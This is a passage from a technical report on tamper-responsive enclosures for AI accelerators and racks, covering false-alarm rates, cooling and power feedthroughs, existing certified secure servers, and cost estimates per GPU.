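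All these changes move a sensor's normal reading away from the factory value, so a monitor that never updates its reference will eventually raise a false alarm. Staat and colleagues warn that updates could also hide an intruder's gradual changes, so the designer should limit how fast and how far the reference can move. If ageing is expected to shift the ratio of two traces by 0.05% over ten years, a total allowance of 0.1% covers twice that shift, but a 5 by 5 mm bypass would still exceed the allowance, however slowly someone made it.

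### How many false alarms a large fleet produces

If *N* enclosures each have a yearly probability *f* of a false alarm, the fleet has N × f false alarms a year on average. The table gives this average for 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures. Its last column applies if the response is permanent and nobody replaces the lost accelerators.

| Yearly rate per enclosure | False alarms a year | Average time between them | Accelerators lost in five years |
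|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 53 minutes | 41% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 hours | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.7 days | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5 weeks | 0.05% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 year | 0.005% |

At an annual false-alarm rate of 1%, the owner of a single security card would expect one false alarm in a century, while the owner of 100,000 accelerators would expect about three a day. Petrie and Aarne ask only that false alarms be rare. For a fleet this size, a target of about 0.1% or lower seems sensible, though the acceptable rate depends on what each false alarm costs.

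Little public evidence exists on the false-alarm rates of real devices. *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, which Götte published online as jaseg, surveys about 30 devices because so little information exists even on how makers construct their meshes. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 1,000 enclosures running for three years. A fleet of 100,000 would accumulate that in 11 days, but this would be too short a test to show the effects of ageing.

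Random noise is the easier problem to manage. Suppose the precise circuit reads the mesh ten times a second, or about 315 million times a year. To keep the false-alarm rate to 0.1% a year, no more than about one reading in 3 × 10¹¹ can be wrong. If the alarm limit is half of the 0.25% signal and the noise follows a normal distribution, the limit has to be about 6.9 standard deviations from the usual reading. The standard deviation of the noise must therefore stay below 0.018%, or one part in 5,500. Nine bits of precision are enough to detect the bypass once, but avoiding false alarms takes 12 to 13, which good measuring chips can deliver.

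False alarms with a shared cause are more dangerous, because an average rate doesn't distinguish them from isolated ones. A rate of 0.1% could mean one isolated false alarm every few days, or a single chiller failure every ten years that disables 1,000 accelerators at once. A fault in the building changes temperature and voltage for many machines at once, which is a strong reason to let these two readings cause only a reset over most of their range.

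Requiring agreement between sensors can also cut false alarms, but it suits only some sensors. The independent triggers that Petrie and Aarne recommend raise the false alarm rate, because the rates of all the sensors add up. Ten sensors with a false alarm rate of 0.1% each give the enclosure a combined rate of about 1%. A cut trace should still trigger a response alone, because a careful intrusion might disturb nothing else. For a slow drift in one zone, the monitor could stop the chip and wait for a second sign of tampering, such as a pressure change or a radio reading.

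Some failures develop gradually enough that a good design can respond before they trigger the tamper alarm. Götte and Scheuermann propose a graceful failover for their spinning HSM, in which a group of devices shares a spare that runs but holds no secrets. When a device detects a weakening battery, mechanical wear or a temperature approaching its limit, it copies its secrets to the spare and deletes its own copy. The same scheme would suit accelerators. A model's weights usually exist elsewhere in encrypted form, so the failing device needs to transfer little more than keys. Training software also already has to recover from ordinary hardware faults.

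An owner could attack failover by causing the warnings that trigger it, for instance by heating the coolant. The failing device should therefore send its keys only to a spare that has proved its identity and shown that its enclosure is intact, and the spare should follow the same rules as the device it replaces. An accelerator that fails without warning would go silent. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal so that someone can investigate when the signal stops. If the tamper response had erased only the old key and left the chip working, an inspector would then look for a hole in the mesh before the manufacturer issued a new key.

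## Enclosing a server or a rack above 100 kilowatts

An enclosure around a whole rack keeps the accelerators, their CPUs and the fast links between them inside one secure volume. Most of the data wiring then doesn't cross the enclosure wall, and one tamper monitor can replace 72 separate ones. But around 200 kW of heat has to leave through a single boundary, and one intrusion or false alarm affects every chip in the rack.

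### What crosses the wall of a 200 kW rack

200 kW is a reasonable round figure for the load of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA's planning guidance gives 227 kW, while its published specifications for a complete site put 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 MW, or 180 kW per 72 GPUs, including the rest of the site's power use.

Removing 200 kW with water that warms by 10 degrees takes a flow of 287 litres a minute. Designers usually run water faster through large pipes than small ones, and at 1.5 m/s the supply and return pipes each need a bore of 6.4 cm. Together the two openings take up 64 cm², about half a percent of the front of a rack 60 cm wide and 220 cm tall.

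Cooling a 200 kW rack with air that warms by 15 degrees takes 11 m³ of air a second. At 5 m/s, that flow needs an inlet of 2.2 m² and an outlet of the same size, but the rack's front is only 1.3 m². If the rack is 120 cm deep, the two openings would take up nearly half of its outer surface, including the floor. Baffles and perforated plates can make an air opening defensible for a single chip, but a 200 kW rack doesn't have enough wall to put them in.

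Electricity is easier to bring in. At 54 V the rack draws 3,700 A. Thick conductors shed heat less readily than thin ones, so a current density of 2 A/mm² is more realistic than the 5 A/mm² assumed for a single module. Each of the two conductors would then be a copper bar 43 mm square and give off about 130 W of heat per metre. At 800 V, which NVIDIA has announced for later racks, the current falls to 250 A, and each conductor would be 13 mm thick and give off about 9 W per metre.

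Today's racks generally take in alternating current and convert it to about 54 V internally. With a three-phase 415 V supply, each phase would carry around 280 A through the enclosure wall. The power supplies would be inside the enclosure and add about 5 kW of heat, even at 97.5% efficiency.

NVIDIA lists 32.4 TB/s of network bandwidth per rack, counting both directions. At 200 Gb/s per optical fibre, that takes about 1,300 fibres, which would fit in a bundle roughly a centimetre across. The NVLink connections between the GPUs carry 216 TB/s and stay inside the enclosure. That is 3 TB/s per GPU, slightly less than the 3.6 TB/s used earlier to size the wiring for a single-GPU enclosure.

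The table repeats the calculation for the 600 kW that Walton estimated for a later NVIDIA rack.

| Feedthrough | 200 kW rack | 600 kW rack |
|---|---|---|
| Water pipes, 10-degree rise, 1.5 m/s | two, 6.4 cm bore | two, 11 cm bore |
| Air openings, 15-degree rise, 5 m/s | two, 2.2 m² each | two, 6.6 m² each |
| Current at 54 V | 3,700 A | 11,100 A |
| Current at 800 V | 250 A | 750 A |

### Why losing the fans matters more than the extra power

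The liquid-cooled racks of the Blackwell generation used cold plates for the GPUs and CPUs but still used fans to cool parts such as network cards and drives. If a 120 kW rack left 15% of its heat, or 18 kW, to the fans, then on the assumptions above the air would need an inlet of about 2,000 cm², or 45 cm square, and an equally large outlet. The pipes carrying the other 102 kW would need only 16 cm² each.

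A fanless 200 kW rack needs pipes of 32 cm² each and no grilles. The rise in power doubles the small opening for the pipes, but full liquid cooling removes the grille opening, which is more than a hundred times larger. NVIDIA already builds its Vera Rubin racks with full liquid cooling and no fans.

The absence of fans also helps radio-based sensors. In tests by Shaygan Tabar and colleagues, a single running fan badly disturbed them. NVIDIA advertises "cable-free modular tray designs" for the NVL72, so fewer loose wires can shift and change the radio pattern. Temperature would be the main remaining disturbance inside a closed Rubin rack. But the metal trays almost fill the rack, and a radio signal from one antenna would not reach most of the spaces between them, so every tray would probably need its own antennas. Nobody appears to have tried this.

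Liquid cooling never captures all the heat, and in a sealed rack the remainder warms the trapped air. If 1% of the 200 kW escaped into that air and could leave only through the walls, with a typical heat transfer coefficient of 8 W/m²K on each side, the air would settle nearly 60 degrees above room temperature. Fins on the pipes or a radiator with one slow fan could instead return this heat to the coolant, though the fan would bring back a little of the radio disturbance.

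A 45°C supply keeps the pipes in a sealed rack far above the dew point of ordinary room air, so water won't condense on the mesh or its connectors.

### Getting the coolant in and out

A module can release its heat through a continuous wall if liquid spreads the heat out first, but a rack has too little surface for this because volume grows faster than surface area as an enclosure gets larger. A wall with liquid on both sides and a 100 µm sensor film in the middle passes 1 kW over 1,000 cm² with a temperature difference of about 11 degrees. At the same temperature difference, 200 kW needs 20 m² of wall, but the rack's whole surface is 9.4 m². Using only the two long sides would require a difference of about 40 degrees, which is the entire temperature allowance between coolant and chip.

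Running two pipes through the wall is far simpler than running a sensor film between the plates of a heat exchanger. A plate heat exchanger folds 20 m² of metal into a small box, and the film could in principle run between its plates, but it would have to continue unbroken around the edges of a great many plates, with a sealed joint at each.

A rack's coolant pipes are a bigger risk than a module's tubes because they are wider. A 6.4 cm pipe has room for large tools, and it leads to a manifold with branches to every tray. A designer can wrap a module's two short tubes in mesh, but in a rack the mesh would have to follow metres of pipework, past dozens of quick disconnects, to every cold plate.

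Closing the boundary at the enclosure wall makes more sense. A perforated sensor plate with 0.2 mm holes, like the one proposed above for a module, would need about 100,000 holes to match the cross-sectional area of one rack pipe. With the same hole spacing as the module plate, it would be 16 cm square and would add a pressure drop of about 4 kPa, a small fraction of the pressure the loop already needs. One large replaceable strainer outside the wall could protect each plate from debris, so each module would not need its own strainer.

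The rack also has room for a heat exchanger inside the boundary. The data centre's water would enter through the perforated plates, pass along one side of the exchanger's metal sheets and leave. A separate loop on the other side would cool the chips, with its pumps under the tamper monitor's control. Like a module's sealed loop, this would protect the chips from a coolant supply controlled by an attacker. The exchanger would reduce the thermal margin by about 5 degrees, on the assumptions used for the sealed module, and take up rack space that could hold computers. Unlike a sealed module, a rack has doors, so staff can replace a failed pump if the enclosure has a safe way to open.

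The chips would still overheat quickly if the cooling failed. With 50 litres of water in the inner loop, the water temperature would rise by about a degree a second at full power.

### Walls, doors and the floor

The 9.4 m² surface needs a sensor mesh on every side, including the bottom, because many data centres have a space below the floor. With one trace every 0.1 mm, about the spacing that Busby and colleagues want, the mesh would contain 94 km of trace.

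One continuous mesh of that size would be useless for detecting a careful bypass, because shorting out a 5 by 5 mm patch would change its resistance by less than three parts in a million. Dividing the mesh into zones of 100 cm² raises the change in the affected zone to the 0.25% that Götte and Scheuermann calculated, but the rack then has about 940 zones. A single circuit that takes 100 microseconds per zone would need 94 milliseconds to read them all. Reading them within a millisecond would require about a hundred circuits in parallel, each of which adds to the battery load and the chance of a false alarm.

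A coarser mesh is enough if something else protects the chips, so it would work for the outer layer of Petrie and Aarne's nested design. With a trace every 5 mm, the total trace length falls to under 2 km. Such a mesh would miss a thin drill but would detect a hole big enough for a hand or an instrument.

Doors are harder to secure than walls. The gap around a door 60 cm wide and 220 cm tall is 5.6 m long, and a thin tool could slip through it unless the door overlaps its frame by several centimetres, with mesh on both overlapping faces. The door's own mesh also needs an electrical connection across the hinge, which wears out with use. A designer could avoid both problems by using bolted panels instead of a door and opening the rack rarely.

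The enclosure must also distinguish a technician from an intruder. *Anti-tamper System* (Sion, 2018), a patent application from Private Machines, describes one way to do this. When someone requests permission to replace a part, the enclosure generates a random number. The manufacturer, or whoever holds the authorising key, signs a message containing that number. If the signature is valid, the enclosure erases some or all of its secrets and switches off some of its tamper detection so that the technician can open it. Otherwise, the protection stays on. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old authorisation.

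Sion also describes a "decoupling interface" between the tamper electronics and the computer they guard, so that a technician can swap the computer without changing the enclosure's security properties. This would help a rack more than a card, because a rack's trays fail and age at different times.

The procedure controls when the rack opens, but not what happens while it is open. An owner with valid authorisation to replace one pump could attach a probe to a cable and close the door. Having independent witnesses at each repair, as Götte and Scheuermann suggest, would help, and so would requiring signatures from several parties before any opening. The cost depends heavily on how often a rack needs a repair visit.

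### One rack enclosure against 72 modules

NVIDIA puts two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU on a single board, which it calls a superchip. The obvious small enclosure would surround one superchip, so a rack would have 36 enclosures. Enclosing each GPU separately would put an enclosure wall across the 1.8 TB/s connection between the GPUs and their CPU.

The table compares enclosures around single GPUs, compute trays of four GPUs, and the complete rack. Its figures are based on a module casing of 30 by 20 by 6 cm, a tray of 80 by 44 by 4.5 cm producing 10 kW, water flowing at 1.5 m/s, and a data rate of 200 Gb/s per wire pair or fibre.

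| | 72 modules | 18 trays | One rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wall area | 13 m² | 15 m² | 9.4 m² |
| Coolant pipes through walls | 144, 7 mm bore | 36, 14 mm bore | 2, 64 mm bore |
| Data pairs or fibres through walls | 11,200 | 9,900 | 1,300 |
| NVLink switches inside | No | No | Yes |
| GPUs lost to one false alarm | 1 | 4 | 72 |

Enclosing the rack takes less mesh and far fewer data feedthroughs. It also avoids the speed loss from encrypting NVLink, because an intruder can't reach those links without going through the enclosure wall.

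As the bottom rows show, if a rack enclosure includes the switches, they don't need their own enclosures, but a single tamper response can disable 72 GPUs. If module and rack enclosures have the same yearly false-alarm rate, the average loss is the same. At 0.1%, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose an average of 100 a year, one at a time with module enclosures or in one or two large events with rack enclosures. But a rack has more zones, joints and door contacts than a module, and if its false-alarm rate were ten times higher, the fleet would lose 1,000 GPUs a year.

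An attacker who opens a rack also gets 72 accelerators at once. To give equal protection, the rack wall would have to take about 72 times as much effort to defeat as a module's wall. That seems unlikely, since the attacker can choose the weakest point on a much larger surface. This is the strongest reason to keep some protection on each chip.

The tamper response in a larger enclosure has to erase more GPUs, but they can all overwrite their memory at once, which takes about 15 milliseconds at the 19.2 TB/s that NVIDIA now lists for each GPU. A 200 kW rack uses only 3 kJ in that time. The rack's smoothing capacitors would be inside the enclosure, so they might supply some of that energy.

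The CPUs' memory is slower. A superchip can have 1.5 TB of it, and overwriting that much at the Vera CPU's published bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s takes more than a second, during which the rack would have to run from stored energy. It would be better to encrypt that memory while the machine runs, with a key held inside the CPU, and erase only the key.

### Servers that already have an enclosure

The ENFORCER R1 from Private Machines is the closest thing to a certified tamper-responsive server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* lists it as a Level 4 enclosure. *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (Private Machines, 2021) describes an inner metal box completely surrounded by a tamper-sensitive membrane, with an outer metal box around that. The inner box can hold an ordinary small server with up to four memory modules. A secure microcontroller called the Security Anchor monitors the membrane, temperature and voltage.

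The Security Anchor constantly sends a random signal through the membrane and checks what comes back. A broken membrane returns the wrong value, and an attacker can't substitute a recording because the signal is random. This method suits a hot machine because a warmer trace still carries the same digital signal, whereas resistance measurements drift with temperature. As described, though, it would miss a bypass that carried the signal around part of the membrane without interrupting it.

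All the connections leave through two ribbon cables, and the battery is outside the boundary. Private Machines also filters the server's power feed, which weakens the power variations an outside observer could measure by at least 100 decibels. The filter is a working example of the kind an accelerator would need, though it carries only a fraction of the current.

The certificate excludes the enclosed server, which must stay switched off for the certificate to remain valid. Switching it on permanently invalidates the certificate and turns a status light blue. The Security Anchor keeps working afterwards, so the membrane may well protect a running server too, but the certified configuration generates almost no heat inside the enclosure.

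Private Machines' marketing gives a different impression. *Private Machines*, a partner page on the website of the software company HashiCorp, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first "cloud-ready server" certified to Level 4. If the SRX1 is built around the R1, as the names suggest, the certification covers the enclosure and its microcontroller, but a buyer could easily assume it also covers the server.

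The heat involved is modest. The motherboards that Private Machines lists carry model numbers from Supermicro's range of small boards, whose processors are rated at roughly 10 to 100 W, less than a twentieth of the power of a Rubin GPU. The certificate database entry sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* gives a sunset date of 23 May 2026, which has passed. A successor, the ENFORCER R2, was waiting for review under the newer FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

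Entrust, a maker of HSMs, uses a vented, tamper-responsive chassis for its nShield appliance. Baffles behind the vents stop anyone inserting objects, and the appliance stops its cryptographic work after tampering. But Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* places the certified Level 3 boundary at a module inside the chassis, and says only that future software releases may extend it to the whole box. So in both products, only the maker vouches for the larger machine around the small, cool core that an independent laboratory has approved.

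### Enclosures designed for AI hardware

TamperSec, a start-up founded by Jonathan Happel, is developing secure physical enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment notice, it says its product prevents changes to AI chips at the nanometre scale. It was seeking engineers to design sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and built-in shielding, and to test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. Another notice, *Cofounder*, describes the enclosures as wrapped around AI chips, which suggests a boundary near the module rather than around the rack.

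These statements come from a company looking for staff, and it doesn't appear to have published any measurements. The temperature difference the enclosure adds at a stated power and the result of an independent attack test would answer most of the important questions.

Petrie and colleagues describe a family of proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Work on these proposals has produced prototypes of parts, including one that uses detailed power measurements to check what an accelerator is doing. A team listed in the directory of PL Network, a network of technology start-ups, reports that it has shown prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and that it has raised philanthropic seed funding. Its directory entry includes no technical results.

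A third prototype covers only the tamper response, with no sensors or enclosure. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a security conference talk, reported tests of physically destroying an older NVIDIA GPU so that nobody could recover its secrets or use it again. Some arrangements destroyed the chip, but others left it intact. The speaker listed permits, containment and safe transport as work still to do, and a rack would multiply these difficulties by 72 in a room where people work. Erasing keys, or using the antifuses that Petrie and Aarne list, would do much less harm in a false alarm or an accident.

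The most concrete recent product protects a chip without an enclosure. In November 2026 AMD introduced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which combine processors with reprogrammable logic. Sugue (2026) reports in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the main one, covering its whole back. The chip won't start if someone tampers with the sensor die or removes it. AMD says no other adaptive chip has built-in protection against attacks through the back of the chip.

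This is close to the silicon sensor plate that looks best on the conduction figures, and it shows that a large manufacturer can bond active sensors across the heat path and sell the result. But these chips are for embedded and networking equipment and draw far less power than an accelerator. They respond to tampering by refusing to start, which is weaker than shutting down a chip that is already running. An accelerator would also need its memory stacks covered. If NVIDIA or AMD built similar sensors into a GPU package, a rack enclosure could use the coarse mesh and rely on the chip to detect fine intrusions.

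### Shielded racks

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) already requires shielded racks in the isolated areas that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. The racks must be built to NSA 94-106, a US specification for rooms and cabinets that block radio waves. Electronics emit faint signals that can reveal what they are processing, and the shielding keeps those signals from escaping.

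Like a tamper-responsive rack, a shielded rack has metal on every side, tight doors and few feedthroughs, but it contains no intrusion sensors and erases nothing. Cutting a hole in it weakens the shielding without setting off an alarm in the rack. Thiergart and colleagues treat tamper protection of the chip as a separate requirement, and note that organisations have to involve the chip vendors years in advance.

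Protection against intrusion relies on the building. The protected rooms have motion sensors and alarms on every entry point, and at least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone is inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes when sensitive material is out in the open and within 15 when it is locked away, which is hundreds of thousands of times slower than a mesh. This response can still work against a thief who has to carry equipment in and out, but not against the owner, who employs the guards.

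Shielding and tamper sensing can share much of the same hardware. NSA 94-106 requires shielding to weaken waves by about 100 decibels at frequencies up to 10 GHz, but a 6.4 cm pipe full of water lets through waves above roughly 0.3 GHz, though the water absorbs some of their energy. If the maker lines the holes in the perforated sensor plate with metal, they are far too narrow for any of these waves, so the plate would block both tools and emissions. The metal cabinet would also protect radio sensors inside it from outside interference. A manufacturer that already sells shielded racks would have to add the mesh, the monitor with its battery, and doors that can detect whether an opening is authorised or forced.

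## What the enclosure costs relative to the hardware

The cost of an enclosure includes making and fitting the casing, as well as engineering and certification. The sensor layer or link encryption may also slow the chip, and sealed hardware is harder to repair and can be destroyed by a false alarm. Only the casing would appear as a line on the invoice, and it is the smallest of these costs on the estimates below.

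### What an accelerator costs

NVIDIA has never confirmed list prices for its racks, so every figure is second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* gives estimates from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, and Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a higher estimate from another bank, Bernstein. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) uses figures from recent purchase orders, altered slightly to hide the buyer's identity. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites an unnamed industry source.

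| Rack of 72 GPUs | Price | Per GPU | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | about $4 million | $56,000 | Morgan Stanley, in Tom's Hardware |
| GB300 | just under $5 million | $69,000 | Purchase orders, in Data Gravity |
| GB300 | $6 to 6.5 million | $83,000 to 90,000 | Unnamed source, in Tom's Hardware |
| Vera Rubin | $5 to 7 million | $69,000 to 97,000 | Unnamed source, in Tom's Hardware |
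| Vera Rubin | $7.8 million | $108,000 | Morgan Stanley, in Tom's Hardware |
| Vera Rubin | $9.1 million | $126,000 | Bernstein, in Zafar |

The two banks disagree about Vera Rubin mainly because of memory. According to 卜's Chinese news article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, Bernstein expects the price of high-bandwidth memory to rise from about $16.60 to $53 a gigabyte by 2027 and NVIDIA to pass the increase on. The unnamed source warned that some of the lower quotes leave out a proper warranty.

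The calculations below use the $7.8 million estimate, or about $108,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the CPUs, switches, storage and cabinet. Morgan Stanley puts the GPU alone at $55,000. Prices are likely to rise further, but by an uncertain amount. Reported prices for the later Rubin Ultra rack, with 144 GPUs, start at $7 million, while Mujtaba (2026) gives $21 million in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*.

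Prices for security cards are even harder to find. IBM makes the best-known Level 4 cards, but its *How to Order* lists no price for either current model and directs buyers to a sales representative. A card's price would be a poor guide to the cost of its enclosure anyway, because IBM sells few cards by the standards of AI hardware and the price also covers cryptographic firmware and support.

### The casing, with cooling hardware as a yardstick

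Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI accelerator. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) saw no major reason to expect a high cost per unit, but said it would depend on the design. They described a prototype costing under $5,000, but most of that was for the AI processor, and the prototype wasn't meant to meet all their security requirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the costs of governance hardware only in words. It calls reusing the performance counters in existing chips the cheapest option, but also the weakest against a determined adversary.

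*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a related system and prices its security controller, switch chips and circuit boards at $2,779 for a box of eight GPUs, or about $350 per GPU. That excludes any tamper-responsive casing.

Cooling hardware is a better cost comparison for the casing, because its makers also mass-produce precise metal parts for the same chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* reports Morgan Stanley's figures of $49,860 for the cooling parts in a GB300 rack, about $690 per GPU, and $55,710 for those in a Vera Rubin rack (then called NVL144), about $770 per GPU. Each cold plate costs $300 in the older rack and $400 in the newer one. Bernstein puts cooling for a Vera Rubin rack at about $160,000, nearly three times Morgan Stanley's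 figure, probably because the two firms count different parts.

On Morgan Stanley's figures, all the pipes, plates and connectors that cool a Vera Rubin rack make up about 0.7% of its price. A mass-produced enclosure with a sensor film, a monitor and a battery could plausibly cost about as much as the cooling parts, so $700 per accelerator is a reasonable low estimate. A more elaborate design, with a ceramic sensor plate and a sealed coolant loop, might cost $4,000, ten times as much as the newer cold plate. Breakage would account for some of that. If bonding the ceramic plate ruins one GPU in a hundred, the loss adds $550 to the cost of each surviving unit.

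The engineering cost per unit depends on how many units share it. Petrie and Aarne imagine a third party spending $10 million to $100 million to develop their whole system, including the guarantee processor and its software. Spread over 100,000 accelerators, that is $100 to $1,000 each. They expect a tamper-evident enclosure to take 2 to 10 person-years to develop. A tamper-responsive one would take more. However, they also expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially to protect model weights, which would spread the cost further.

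Certification fees would add little per unit at that scale. Even $2 million, a deliberately high guess, comes to $20 for each of 100,000 accelerators. But certificates also expire, and NIST's *Certificate #4553*, for IBM's 4769 card, had a sunset date of 21 September 2026. A casing redesigned for each GPU generation would need a new certificate each time, and the wait can be long. In 2026 one HSM maker's appliance spent at least 181 days on the official list of modules in process, according to sec-certs.

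Engineering and parts together cost $800 per accelerator in the low case and $5,000 in the high case, or 0.7% and 4.6% of the $108,000.

### Colder water, slower chips and encrypted links

An owner can supply colder water to make up for the 12 degrees that a greased sensor plate uses on a Rubin GPU. Each GPU accounts for about 3.2 kW of the rack's heat. If a chiller uses one unit of electricity for every six units of heat it removes and has to run all year, the extra electricity is about 4,600 kWh per GPU, which costs $460 a year at 10 cents per kWh. An owner whose building already runs chillers would pay much less.

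The alternative is to cap the chip's power. A Vera Rubin rack uses 20% more power at its highest setting than at its efficient one, and Chu and colleagues report that performance rises by much less than 20%. If it rises by 10%, going back to the efficient setting loses 9% of the computing, worth about $2,800 a year on the figures below, and saves about $440 of electricity. Colder water is clearly the better deal where it is available. Several large cloud companies and AI labs already ran earlier GPUs below full power, and an owner who would do that anyway loses nothing from the cap.

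Extra fans and pumps add little to the cost. The ventilated enclosure described earlier needs perhaps 33 W more fan power for a 1 kW chip, which costs $29 a year.

Encrypting the links between separately enclosed GPUs can cost far more in lost performance than the enclosures. In the Blackwell measurements, encryption reduced performance by 1 to 3% for tuned inference and by at least 10% for training on eight GPUs.

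### The yearly bill for one enclosed accelerator

A simple formula puts these costs together:

annual cost = E / L + H × (u + a) + V × c

Here *E* is the price of the enclosure, *L* is its service life in years, and *H* is the price of the hardware sealed inside it. *u* is the share of that hardware lost each year to faults that the seal makes unrepairable, and *a* is the share lost each year to permanent false alarms. *V* is the value of a year's computing, and *c* is the share of that value lost because of the enclosure.

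Data Gravity's figures for the GB300 can be used to estimate *V*. Data Gravity adds about $0.7 million for installation to the price of a rack, writes off the total over five years, and adds rent for data-centre space at about $196 per kilowatt per month. The same method gives $2.2 million a year, or about $31,000 per GPU, for a $7.8 million rack drawing 227 kW.

For *H*, a casing around a single accelerator seals in the $55,000 GPU, its power converters and part of the board, together worth about $60,000.

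| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure price (*E*) | $800 | $5,000 |
| Service life (*L*) | 5 years | 5 years |
| Sealed hardware (*H*) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Faults made unrepairable (*u*) | 0.4% a year | 3% a year |
| Permanent false alarms (*a*) | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
| Value of a year's computing (*V*) | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Computing lost (*c*) | 1% | 12% |
| **Enclosure, per year** | $160 | $1,000 |
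| **Hardware lost, per year** | $300 | $2,400 |
| **Computing lost, per year** | $310 | $3,720 |
| **Total, per year** | $770 | $7,120 |

The low case is a soldered sensor plate on a GPU running tuned inference. The high case is a GPU used for training that loses 10% of its computing to encrypted links, with another 2% allowed for colder water.

The two loss rates are assumptions and the weakest numbers in the table. Public data on how often accelerators fail are scarce, and there are none on how often a seal would prevent a repair. A GPU that dies outright doesn't count towards *u*, because the owner would have lost it even without the enclosure. Only faults that a technician could normally fix cheaply count, such as a bad voltage converter, a leaking joint or a worn connector.

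Lost computing is the largest item in the high case and about equal to lost hardware in the low case. The enclosure itself accounts for about a fifth of the low total and a seventh of the high total. A year of computing costs $31,000, so the low total is 2.5% of that and the high total is 23%.

The high figure depends heavily on the choice of *c*. An owner who already encrypts the links, for instance to keep a customer's model secret, shouldn't count that cost as part of the enclosure's. Without it, the high case falls to about $4,000 a year, and lost hardware becomes the largest item. Using market prices would raise the figure. Data Gravity cites a listed rental price of $10.50 an hour for the older GB200, which at 80% use would be about $74,000 a year. Prices under committed contracts are well below that, but an operator with customers waiting loses more than the cost of the computing.

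The formula also counts every lost accelerator at its full purchase price. Straight-line depreciation would have written off half of that price after two and a half years. On that basis, the hardware term would be about half as large, and the case against the enclosure would depend even more on lost computing.

### Sealing one accelerator, a tray or a rack

A larger enclosure costs less per accelerator to build, but a cheap fault can strand much more hardware. If nobody may ever open the enclosure and any unrepairable fault puts it out of use, the yearly chance of losing an enclosure with *n* accelerators is

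share lost = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ × (1 − a)

This assumes the same false alarm rate for every size of enclosure, which favors the rack. The table values the sealed hardware per GPU at $60,000 for the single enclosure, $97,500 for a tray of four (Tom's Hardware reports that trays could make up about 90% of a server's cost) and $108,000 for the rack.

| | One accelerator | Tray of 4 | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
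| Share lost a year, low case | 0.5% | 1.7% | 25% |
| Share lost a year, high case | 4% | 12% | 89% |
| Cost per GPU a year, never opened | $300 to 2,400 | $1,600 to 12,000 | $27,000 to 96,000 |
| Cost per GPU a year, authorised repairs | $100 to 900 | $140 to 1,300 | $170 to 1,600 |

A rack that must be scrapped after a single fault is unaffordable, even at the low fault rate. At the high rate, nearly nine in ten racks would be scrapped within a year. A sealed tray is tolerable only if faults are rare.

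The last row allows authorised repairs but still treats false alarms as permanent. It assumes that each repair visit costs $10,000 for technicians, witnesses and resealing, plus a day of lost computing from everything inside. With repairs allowed, the size of the enclosure hardly affects the cost, and the rack enclosure goes from absurdly expensive to cheap.

The low cost of repair visits is slightly misleading for a rack, though. A dead GPU in its own casing can be swapped whole, as Petrie and colleagues point out in their 2024 report, so the enclosure stays shut. In a sealed rack, someone must open the wall for every dead GPU, switch or pump. If all such faults together come to 10% per accelerator per year (another assumption), a rack needs about seven openings a year. That costs about $1,600 per GPU, roughly half of the $3,100 that encrypted links cost in the high case. An owner who mainly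 trains models might therefore prefer the rack on cost, but opening the wall so often gives a dishonest owner more chances to tamper.

Another option is to leave broken parts in place. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that fail. A rack with no repairs would have one or two dead accelerators after five years in the low case and about ten in the high case. Averaged over the five years, the rack would lose 1% of its computing in the low case and 7% in the high case, worth $310 and about $2,200 a year per GPU. So a fully sealed rack can be affordable if it keeps running after some of its parts fail.

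Whether a rack can work around a failed device depends on its network. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in a design like the NVL72, where central switches connect all the GPUs, than in a grid like the one Google uses for its TPUs, where a single dead device disrupts the routing. The pumps, switches and power supplies would also need spares, because the failure of a shared part could stop the whole rack.

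NVIDIA has eliminated cables from the Vera Rubin compute tray, which helps enclosures of every size. Chu and colleagues report that cables were the main point of failure when assembling GB200 and GB300 systems. NVIDIA says the cable-free design cuts the assembly of a tray from two hours to five minutes. Fewer loose connections should also mean fewer faults after sealing, although the failures Chu and colleagues describe occurred during assembly, not in service.

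### Small change next to the chip?

Petrie and colleagues expected the enclosure to add little to the cost of a GPU. The numbers support this for the casing itself. An $800 casing costs about as much as the cooling parts, which are not seen as a barrier to buying a rack. Even a $5,000 casing costs less than the difference between the two banks' estimates for the same rack, about $18,000 per GPU. The casing's share of the price also falls as GPUs get more expensive.

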